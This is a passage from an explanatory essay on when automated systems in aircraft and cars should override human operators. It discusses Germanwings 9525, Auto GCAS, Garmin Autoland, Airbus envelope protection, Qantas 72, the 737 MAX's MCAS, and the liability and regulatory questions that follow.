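All of this assumes that a person who insists on regaining control is trying to avoid harm, which is not always true. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The aircraft descended from 38,000 feet for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, concluded that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately.

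Most of the conditions for an override were met. The harm was extreme, and warnings were useless against someone who wanted the crash. A computer with a terrain map could have calculated that a descent to 100 feet would end in a mountain. It would not have needed to know the co-pilot's motive, because a confused pilot on the same path would have been in the same danger. It could also have levelled off or climbed, which would have been fairly safe. But Billings required that a pilot be able to countermand the machine easily, and this co-pilot presumably would have done so.

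An override that the pilot can't cancel would probably have stopped this descent. However, a designer has to choose one rule for every flight, and on most flights a pilot who overrules the machine will have a good reason, such as a false terrain warning or a faulty sensor. The computers of Air France 447 rejected their airspeed readings because the readings disagreed. If a machine's sensors were wrong but agreed with each other, it could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground, and its pilots would be unable to stop it. Deliberate crashes by airline pilots are so rare that even a very infrequent fault of this kind might kill more people than the override saved.

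Hard protection against a determined pilot would have to cover more than the target altitude, because the pilot could also shut down the engines or cut the fuel. Pilots need those controls in a fire, so taking them away would create new dangers.

Another possibility is to keep manual override but give someone besides the pilot a say in it. The machine could require a second crew member to agree before it yields control, or let the airline countermand the pilot from the ground. Requiring a second person fails if that person is injured or locked out, and control from the ground gives hijackers and hackers a new target. Cockpit doors had already raised this problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced doors to keep attackers out. The crew could enter an emergency code from outside, but the person inside could block it in case an attacker had forced someone to reveal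 the code. Because this safeguard gave the final say to whoever was in the cockpit, it favoured the wrong person on this flight.

The principle that "the human must have final authority" does not specify which human. The captain of flight 9525 was legally in command and was trying to break down the door. A machine that overrode the co-pilot on the captain's behalf would have upheld human authority. Such a machine is difficult to build because it must reliably identify whose instructions to follow.

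The BEA's recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' mental health, the loss of income that discourages them from reporting illness, and the limits of medical confidentiality. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, then relaxed this advice in 2016. These measures are meant to prevent a dangerous pilot from being alone at the controls, and they leave the pilot's authority over the aircraft intact. That seems reasonable to me for the airliners of 2015, though it means the machine will not stop a pilot who gets past the other safeguards.

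### Who is responsible after an override

If responsibility requires authority, it should follow authority during an override. A driver can't reasonably be held responsible for where the car goes in the two seconds after it cancels his steering. The company that designed the override and chose its threshold is a better candidate for that responsibility. If the driver overpowers soft protection, he has taken back the decision and should usually be responsible for the result, but less so if the car stiffened the wheel without displaying a reason.

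The moment after an override is harder to judge. A car may brake needlessly, then return control at low speed in fast traffic, leaving the driver to avoid the lorry behind. The driver has authority again, but in a situation he did not create. If there is a crash, investigators need a record of what the machine detected, what it did, and when each party had control. Billings wanted automation that could explain its actions on request. He recognised that there may be no time for this in an emergency, so pilots need to know the machine's rules beforehand.

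Civil liability can partly follow this reasoning. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective override can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. The driver may still face a traffic charge under national law. He may also face blame when the machine fails to intervene, because he was supposed to be driving.

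Inagaki reports that Japanese authorities feared drivers would stop paying attention if a car handled every emergency. The country at first allowed automatic emergency braking only to make crashes less severe, and Itoh wrote in 2008 that Japan prohibited systems designed to avoid crashes altogether. Inagaki doubted that drivers would become inattentive, because a driver who relies on the brakes for a few seconds gains almost nothing and risks his life. This argument is convincing for the emergency itself, but less so for the driving beforehand, when a driver who trusts the brakes can look at his phone.

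### What the law requires

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan noted that if this means the human must always be in control, a machine is not allowed to brake or steer on its own. The convention doesn't bind every country. The United States and Japan, for example, are parties to an older convention of 1949.

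Two amendments have since loosened the requirement. Under the first, in force since March 2016, a system that influences how a vehicle is driven is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the international technical regulations for vehicles. A system that does not meet them is still compatible if the driver can override it or switch it off. A way back to manual control is therefore sufficient under the convention but not always necessary, and hard protection can be lawful if the technical regulations allow it.

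The second amendment added Article 34bis, which came into force on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Under the article, a car counts as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the applicable technical and national rules. The definition of such a system, given in the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), requires it to control the vehicle "on a sustained basis". An emergency brake that acts for two seconds does not seem to fit that definition, so the 2016 amendment is more relevant to most machine overrides.

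The European Union's AI Act instead protects people's ability to override the machine. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

This does not ban machine overrides. The person who oversees the system need not be the person it overrides, so a system might block a machine operator's command as long as a supervisor can reverse the block. The Act also leaves cars and civil aircraft largely to their own legislation, which EU lawmakers are to develop with requirements such as Article 14 in mind.

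Article 14 does not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

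## Taking control when the person has not acted

Drivers in Inagaki and Itoh's simulator accepted automatic braking as readily as a warning, probably because the car only did what they had failed to do. Since 2014, American fighter pilots have flown with the same kind of override, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground.

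The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) addresses "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when the pilot blacks out in a hard turn, loses sense of which way is up, or concentrates so closely on a target that he loses track of his altitude. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths in Air Force statistics. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory over nearly three decades.

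Earlier systems only warned the pilot. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), this was not enough because warning systems are prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot can't respond, and a conscious one may misread the warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver.

### Predicting the escape

Auto GCAS uses navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a stored map of ground heights. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with the terrain. The pilot flies as usual while the predicted path clears the ground. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the normal force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

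The height needed for the pull-up is roughly

height lost = v² · (1 − cos θ) / ((n − 1) · g)

where v is the speed, θ the angle of the dive, n the strength of the pull in multiples of gravity, and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose an F-16 is diving towards flat ground at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so that it loses 125 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up takes about 210 metres. If the aircraft first needs a second to roll upright, the recovery has to start at about 340 metres, which is 2.7 seconds before impact. With a gentler 2 g pull-up, it would have to start at about 980 metres, almost eight seconds before impact. A more violent recovery can therefore wait longer, and waiting longer gives the pilot more chance to recover by himself.

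Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one such recovery. A foreign trainee was practising air combat when he passed out in a turn, without the narrowing vision that usually warned him. He woke to his instructor repeating "recover" over the radio. After about a second of confusion, he saw the ground coming up and began to pull back on the stick. Auto GCAS had already started to roll the aircraft upright, and his pull added to the recovery.

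### Why the system waits so long

Fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so having the aircraft pull up earlier to leave a margin for error could mean taking the controls during an attack, which would itself be dangerous. Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off, and if it annoyed them, they would soon do so and lose its protection.

The developers therefore measured how late a recovery has to be before pilots stop regarding it as interference. In tests described by Lyons and colleagues, pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the pilot's comfort limit and the last moment at which the aircraft's hardest recovery would still clear the ground, and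 the machine has to act within that time.

Earlier designers had judged interference by height above the ground. Time was a better measure, because 300 metres is ample in level flight but very little in a steep dive. A single equation approximated the acceptable time well, and it could be used for every type of aircraft as long as the recovery used much of that aircraft's ability to manoeuvre.

The design has three priorities, in this order:

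1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid a collision with the ground.

The ranking, which puts collision avoidance last, determines what the system does when the software lacks good information. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which comes from a project to build open-source versions for other aircraft, gives the example of an orientation sensor whose readings the software can't verify. The system then switches itself off, because a recovery based on the wrong orientation could fly the aircraft into the ground. If the readings are good but a collision isn't clearly imminent, the second priority also requires the system to do nothing.

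Nobody can guarantee that a system will meet the first priority, or that it will never make a situation worse, as Billings demanded. Designers can instead measure whether the system causes far less harm than it prevents.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what made them trust the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked that it flew the recovery they had trained to fly themselves, and that two arrowheads on the display moved together as a recovery approached, so it didn't surprise them. These pilots were experts with long experience of the system, so ordinary squadron pilots may have been harder to convince.

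The same arrowheads could encourage a pilot to fly closer to the ground than he otherwise would, though the design assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had the system. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much might use it as a combat tool, diving lower because he expects the aircraft to pull up for him.

Late activation also makes it dangerous to cancel the recovery. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, notes that pilots insist on having final authority, and the F-16's system has a pilot override. But in the dive above, a pilot who held the aircraft down for half a second would lose more than 60 metres that the recovery needed. A disoriented pilot may well do that, because the correct manoeuvre can feel wrong to him.

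### Thirteen pilots and twelve aircraft

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli branch gave the same figures as minimums in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, presumably because it predates the latest rescue.

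Each "save" is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Ocho was awake and pulling before his aircraft had fully recovered, and we can't know whether his own pull would have been enough. Some of the 13 might have survived without help. The accident record is stronger evidence. The VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no accidents of this type in the eight years or more since it received Auto GCAS. These crashes used to cause three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

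A count of rescues leaves out the times the aircraft pulled up unnecessarily. Military users accept some of these because of technical limits and the demands of combat flying. Thuloweit mentions, without giving details, that testers were working on fixes for problems that had come up in service.

A known weakness of Auto GCAS is that it can fail along with the equipment around it. On 6 May 2023 an F-16C crashed at Osan Air Base in South Korea during a routine training flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that part of the aircraft's electrical power failed 11 seconds after takeoff. In less than 30 seconds the aircraft lost several essential systems, including Auto GCAS and the navigation system that shows the pilot where the horizon is. Pilots especially need Auto GCAS when they cannot tell where the horizon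 is, so a single fault can both create the need for the system and disable it.

The services apparently consider the system's record good enough to put it on more aircraft. The F-35 began receiving the technology in 2019, and the F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. The US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

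### Why light aircraft are harder

Small private aircraft could gain more from such a system than fighters have. In the United States, general aviation, which is mostly small personal aircraft, accounted for 62% of civil flying hours from 2000 to 2019 but more than 95% of the deaths. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that automatic ground avoidance could prevent up to about a quarter of fatal general aviation accidents.

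A light aircraft lacks the power to climb steeply away from a mountain as the F-16 does, but it flies slowly and can turn in a small space. The software therefore predicts at least three escape paths, a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side, and chooses one.

Hook and colleagues tested a NASA version tuned for a light aircraft in more than 60,000 simulated flight conditions, using a model of the Cessna 172, a common four-seat trainer. The system prevented a collision in 98.45% of them. It did slightly better with right-hand climbing turns (98.78%) than with left-hand ones (96.61%), for which it predicted the flight path less accurately. Many of the failures happened in steep mountains when the aircraft was barely fast enough to fly.

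To measure interference, researchers used tracking data from more than 8,000 real flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles to calculate when the software would have taken over. It would have taken over needlessly at least once in 34% of the flights. The data cover about 3,000 hours of flying, so this is almost one needless takeover per hour.

Nearly all of these happened near an airport. A landing aircraft descends towards the ground on purpose, so on this measure it resembles one about to crash. A rule that suppressed activations near runways helped considerably, but the software still reacted to pilots practising landings or simulated engine failures. A needless takeover there could itself cause an accident, because the aircraft is low, slow and near other traffic.

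LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report more favourable results. They flew a different version of the NASA software for 61 hours in a real aircraft and found few needless activations, though they also found critical deficiencies in the software. At the rate that Hook and colleagues calculated, they should have had dozens of needless activations. The versions differed, and test flights may include fewer of the landing exercises that triggered needless activations. Some of the 34% may also come from the method. The tracking data lacked details such as bank angle, which the researchers had to reconstruct, and at least one false activation came from an error in the recorded altitude. However, the replay covers far more ordinary flying, and student pilots circling an airport are among the people who would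 use the system.

### How good the machine has to be

LeClair and colleagues wrote their report for the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to decide whether such a system is safe enough for private aircraft. They distinguish a nuisance activation, in which the system works as designed but acts too early, from an erroneous one, in which a fault such as a mistake in the terrain map makes it act for no good reason. Letting a nuisance activation continue is not dangerous, but an erroneous one may steer a safe aircraft towards the ground.

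To weigh the harm against the benefit, they borrow a measure from systems that keep aircraft from hitting each other:

risk ratio = (collisions it can't address + collisions it fails to prevent + collisions it causes) / collisions without it

Suppose a group of aircraft would have 100 collisions with the ground without the system. The system can't address 10 of them, for instance because it is inactive when the landing gear is down. It acts on another 5 but fails to prevent them, and it causes 2 new ones. That leaves 17 collisions, so the risk ratio is 0.17 and the system removes 83% of the risk.

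In the ratio, a death the system causes counts the same as one it fails to prevent. Yet unlike a pilot whom the system fails to save, one whom it flies into a hill was not already in trouble. LeClair and colleagues therefore distinguish the two. They propose to tolerate up to one failure to clear the terrain per 1,000 flight hours. For errors that create a risk of collision, they propose a limit of one per 10,000 hours near airports and one per 100,000 hours en route.

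Their limit for nuisance activations is one per 1,000 hours of cruising over mountains, and up to one per ten hours of continuous low flying there. General aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. If a quarter of those were preventable, that would be about one preventable fatal crash per 400,000 hours, and a system at the stricter limit would take over needlessly about 400 times for each one it prevented. Pilots would turn the system off unless they found those needless takeovers tolerable.

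The later a machine takes over, the easier it is for the rescue to count as a success. LeClair and colleagues argue that the machine only has to fail less often than an average pilot would from the same position. That pilot would usually recover with ten seconds left, so the machine would have to be excellent, but hardly any pilot would recover with one second left, so even a mediocre machine would be an improvement. Air Force testers consider a dive routine if it leaves more than eight seconds to notice and correct an error, and high-risk if it leaves less than two and a half. They require a well-tested automatic recovery if it leaves less than one and a half seconds. LeClair and colleagues think it acceptable for the machine to take over from a disoriented civilian pilot with four to ten seconds left.

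This argument justifies a takeover only as a rescue. If a takeover would itself create a danger, the pilot's ability to disconnect the system is an important safeguard. On a clear day he can see from the window that the system is wrong. In cloud he has to compare instruments first, and may not have time. LeClair and colleagues therefore want distinctive visual and spoken warnings during a takeover, partly so that the pilot can catch an error and partly so that he doesn't disconnect a recovery that is saving him. They advise against a sound just before the takeover, because it would bring back the false alarms that late activation avoids.

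### Garmin Autoland in Colorado

Garmin's Autoland can land an aircraft when the pilot is unconscious. It selects a nearby airport, reports the emergency to air traffic control and avoids obstacles on the way. About 1,700 aircraft have it, according to RTTNews' *Garmin Autoland Makes First Real-World Emergency Landing After In-Flight Crisis*.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, suddenly lost cabin pressure. According to AIN (2026), the pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically when the cabin pressure fell below the prescribed safe level. The pilots remained conscious but left Autoland on, which they described as conservative judgement under their emergency authority. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

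Controllers heard an automated message about pilot incapacitation. Buffalo River Aviation, the operator, later explained that the message was part of the system's normal alerts. The FAA was investigating the event.

Autoland had inferred the pilots' condition from its measurement of the cabin pressure. It was wrong, because their masks worked, but the trigger was still sensible. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often before the person notices, so a crew's own opinion of whether they are fit to fly is unreliable when the cabin loses pressure. If the system waited until the pilots had clearly passed out, they might fly badly for several minutes first.

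The false message could have caused problems, because controllers who believe that nobody is flying will clear other traffic out of the way and won't expect a pilot to answer. A message that the crew "may be" incapacitated would have been accurate and would probably have had the same effect.

This landing is good evidence that Autoland can fly a real aircraft to a runway in an emergency. It doesn't show that Autoland saved anyone, because the crew might have landed safely themselves. The override was also unusual because two people who could have objected chose not to. They had a problem with the aircraft to think about, and letting Autoland fly may well have been the best use of their equipment.

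### A danger the machine can measure

Neither Auto GCAS nor Autoland has to work out the pilot's mental state. In Inagaki and Sheridan's probability model, the machine has to detect both the danger and the person's failure to respond. Auto GCAS needs almost nothing extra to detect the failure to respond, because it acts late. If an aircraft is within a second of the last possible recovery and still diving, it hardly matters whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or staring at a target, because any pilot who was going to pull up in good time would have done so.

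The danger is also narrowly defined. Software can use geometry to calculate whether a predicted path meets the ground, and a gauge can measure cabin pressure. Performance gets worse when the danger is harder to define, as it did when the NASA software had to handle aircraft that were landing. The response is equally limited, since an F-16 has one recovery manoeuvre, which pilots already know and which lasts only until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

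Autoland departs from this pattern, taking over for the rest of the flight and well before a crash is imminent. This is acceptable because a crew with a pressurisation failure might land at the nearest suitable airport anyway, and a crew that disagrees has minutes to take back control, whereas the pilot of a diving F-16 has almost no time.

### Carrying the design over to cars

An emergency brake can work the same way as Auto GCAS, using the distance to the vehicle ahead instead of a terrain map and braking hard instead of pulling up. The difficulty is that a driver can also avoid the obstacle by steering round it.

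Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. To stop in time, it has to start braking at least 1.6 seconds before it would hit the lorry. A driver who can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared needs only 0.9 seconds to move over two metres and pass. Between 1.6 and 0.9 seconds before the collision, a driver who hasn't braked may be inattentive or may be about to change lanes.

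If the car brakes at 1.6 seconds, it avoids the crash but will sometimes brake for a driver who was in control. If it waits until 0.9 seconds, it will rarely be wrong about the driver, but it will hit the lorry at about 16 metres per second. Braking even that late removes more than half of the energy of the impact. Below about 14 metres per second (51 kilometres per hour) this conflict does not arise, because the last chance to steer comes before the last chance to brake. Waiting until the last moment therefore has almost no drawback in town, but on a motorway the designer has to trade needless braking against the severity of the crashes that remain.

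Stopping for a driver who has collapsed is a different problem, because there may be no obstacle yet and so no last moment to wait for. The car has to check whether she is conscious, which it can do by warning her. Suppose that when a driver has made no input for some seconds, there is a 0.1% chance that she is unconscious, and that a conscious driver would ignore any one warning 10% of the time. If the warnings are independent, the chance that she is unconscious rises to 1% after one unanswered warning, 9% after two, 50% after three and 91% after four.

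This is a reason for the car to escalate in steps. It can begin with a chime, which barely disturbs an alert driver, then sound a louder alarm, then brake briefly so that she feels it. If she still doesn't respond, it would switch on the hazard lights and slow to a halt, as Regulation 157 requires of an automated car whose driver doesn't take over. She can cancel at any stage by steering or pressing a pedal. The car has to stay in its lane in the meantime, so a car that can brake but not steer has to start slowing much sooner.

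The warnings are independent only if they reach the driver in different ways. A driver playing loud music may miss four chimes as easily as one, and a car that counted each missed chime as separate evidence would greatly overestimate the probability that she had collapsed. Failure to react to a jolt from the brakes is better evidence than failure to react to another sound, since few conscious drivers would fail to react to a jolt.

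## Blocking or countering what a person is doing

Auto GCAS usually acts for a pilot who has failed to act. A machine can also block or counter a command that a person is giving. Drivers in the simulator studies accepted this form of help least. Computers on airliners have blocked some of their pilots' commands since 1988, when the Airbus A320 entered service.

### Flight envelope protection

An aircraft's "flight envelope" is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore check a command against the envelope before carrying it out.

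ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, names five limits that an Airbus A330 enforces when its systems are working normally:

- **Angle of attack,** the angle at which the wing meets the air. Beyond a critical angle the wing rapidly loses lift, which is a stall.
- **Load factor,** the force on the aircraft in multiples of gravity. With the flaps retracted, the computers keep it between −1 and 2.5 g.
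- **Pitch,** which they keep between about 30 degrees nose-up and 15 degrees nose-down.
- **Bank,** which they keep below 67 degrees.
- **Speed.** If the aircraft flies too fast, they raise the nose.

The bank and load limits are consistent, because the load factor in a level turn is 1/cos(bank angle), or about 2.5 g at 67 degrees.

These limits are hard, so a pilot who pulls the sidestick fully back gets only as much as the computers allow. After certain equipment failures, however, the computers switch to "alternate law", which drops some of the protections, and after further failures to "direct law", which has none. Air France 447 lost its stall protection in this way.

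Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, have softer limits, which the pilot can exceed by using enough force. The control wheel pushes back if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, and the column becomes harder to pull back as the aircraft approaches a stall.

The best argument for hard limits is that they let a pilot use the aircraft's full performance without being careful. If a mountain appears out of cloud, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back, and the computers will stop the wing from stalling. Without that limit, the pilot has to find the point where the wing stalls by feel, and may stop short of it or go past it.

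The 2009 landing of US Airways flight 1549, an A320, on the Hudson River partly supports this argument. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the protections let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall, but it also found that the computers had weakened his last nose-up commands before the aircraft hit the water.

The best argument for soft limits is that an aircraft can withstand more load than its limits allow. Regulators require the structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, so an airliner limited to 2.5 g should survive 3.75 g. Suppose the airliner is diving at 20 degrees and 200 metres per second. By the pull-up formula used for the F-16, it needs about 165 metres to level off at 2.5 g, but only 90 metres at 3.75 g. If the ground is 120 metres below, the pilot must be able to exceed the limit to avoid a crash, even though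 doing so may damage the aircraft.

In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell from 41,000 feet to below 10,000. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, which bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, but everyone survived. A computer that limited the bank might have kept the aircraft from rolling over. Loss of control is a leading cause of airline deaths and escapes like this one are rare, so hard limits on pilots' commands probably save more people than they endanger, provided that the computers have accurate data on the aircraft's speed and angles.

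### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, the flight control computers of a Qantas A330 acted on a false angle of attack. The aircraft was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. Three identical units measured airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other data, and sent the results to the flight control computers. One unit began to send short bursts of false values, or "spikes", among the true ones. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) thinks the unit was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another, so that an altitude, for example, might arrive labelled as an angle of attack. Investigators could not establish what triggered this.

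The flight control computers had a filter for such errors. They compared the three angle-of-attack readings and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed significantly from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

This dealt well with a single spike. But the computers could accept a second spike if it arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as they stopped using the remembered value. If the true angle were 2 degrees, as is typical in cruise, and the faulty unit reported 50, the average would be 26 degrees, which would indicate a stall. Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the software in the early 1990s without finding this gap, because it had not fully considered the effect of frequent spikes.

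The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the fault began, and the captain took manual control. The crew then received warnings that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast. The speed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. He also asked the second officer to call the first officer back from a rest break.

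Before the first officer could return, the nose dropped sharply. The computers had moved the elevators in response to a stall that wasn't happening. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 690 feet before he could start climbing back to 37,000 feet.

The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened. The accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of these people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

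Less than three minutes after the first dive, while the crew were working through fault messages, the aircraft dived again. It reached 3.5 degrees nose-down, lost 400 feet, and again did not respond to the captain's sidestick for at least two seconds.

The crew did not know what had caused the dives and feared a third, so they diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia. New fault messages kept pushing older ones down the screen, and the false stall and speed warnings continued. The crew switched off one of the flight control computers on advice from Qantas engineers in Sydney, but this made no difference. The captain flew by hand, adjusted the trim manually and descended in wide turns. He landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

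The computers had switched to alternate law three seconds after the second dive began, and no longer protected the aircraft against high angles of attack. The crew received a message that protections had been lost, but it was unlikely to reassure them because they didn't know that a protection had caused the dives.

The crew also had an override, a button that would have switched off the air data from the faulty unit. They had little reason to press it, because the only fault message about the unit concerned its other half, which measures the aircraft's position and motion. Airbus later gave crews a procedure for this fault and redesigned the filter.

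The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, and judged a worse outcome very unlikely. The accident was rare enough to meet the certification limits for such failures. A hard override is easier to defend when it is this rare and brief, though the same two-second override would be much more dangerous close to the ground.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

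The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack the engines help push the nose up, so the pilot doesn't have to pull the column as hard as certification rules require. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

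MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor. In one activation it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilot could counter this with thumb switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released them. It was therefore a soft protection, but the pilot might have to overpower it repeatedly. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot moved it back only 2, the stabiliser would be 2 degrees out of place after four rounds.

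Boeing had also removed a more instinctive way to resist MCAS. Pulling back on a 737's control column normally stops the electric motor from trimming the nose down, but Boeing disabled this cut-off for MCAS because the system had to work while a pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still stop MCAS with two switches that turned off the electric trim altogether.

The pilots' manuals and training did not explain MCAS. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the familiar problem of a stabiliser moving by itself and correct it within a few seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator without reproducing the sensor fault that could cause such an activation. The test pilots therefore didn't face the other alarms that the fault would produce.

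On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The stall warning began shaking the captain's control column, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The crew countered it more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who pressed the thumb switches more briefly, and the stabiliser kept moving further nose-down. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 11 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

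Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they turned off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. Their maintenance report didn't mention the stall warning or that they had used the switches to turn off the trim. In its 2019 report, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, the reliance on one sensor, and the lack of guidance about MCAS. Boeing had intended an alert to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which this one lacked.

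After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to turn off the electric trim. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, took off from Addis Ababa, and the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor soon jumped to about 75 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the crew turned off the electric trim. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

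Ethiopia's investigators concluded in 2022 that the repeated MCAS commands were the most probable cause of the crash. The NTSB and France's BEA agreed that MCAS was central, but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions and training. Reducing thrust early might well have kept the hand wheel usable. But this crew knew about the first crash and used the switches they had been told to use, so the accident is strong evidence that Boeing relied too heavily on pilots.

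Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS and the training.

| | Original MCAS | After the redesign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | One, alternating between flights | Both; if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight |
| Activations | Repeated while the reading stays high | One each time the angle of attack becomes high |
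| Strength | Could exceed what the pilot could offset by pulling on the column | Always leaves the pilot able to control pitch with the column alone |
| Pilots' knowledge | No explanation in manuals or training | Explained in manuals, with simulator training |

Like the drone with its two satellite receivers, the new MCAS can't identify which sensor is wrong, so it stays off when they disagree, even if the aircraft is close to a stall. This is sensible because the aircraft doesn't depend on MCAS; European regulators found it stable when they flew it with MCAS off. That also makes the original design harder to defend, since Boeing had given a function with a modest benefit enough power to crash the aircraft.

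Comparing sensors would probably have prevented both crashes, but it isn't enough by itself. Qantas 72 had three sensors and software that compared them, and a false reading still got through. The limits on repetition and strength still protect the pilots if the comparison fails.

### When a car ignores the accelerator

A driver who mistakenly presses the accelerator instead of the brake wants the car to stop. When it surges forward, he may press harder because he believes his foot is on the brake. In this unusual case, a car that overrides his command by ignoring the pedal helps him do what he intended.

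Older drivers appear to make pedal errors more often. In Japan they are eight times as likely to make them as other drivers, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. The article also cites British crash data in which seven out of eight such cases involved automatics. Japan proposed an international standard, which led to UN Regulation 175 on "acceleration control for pedal error". It came into force on 23 June 2025, according to the treaty records of the United Nations (2024). The regulation sets out what acceleration control systems must do, and each country decides whether to require them.

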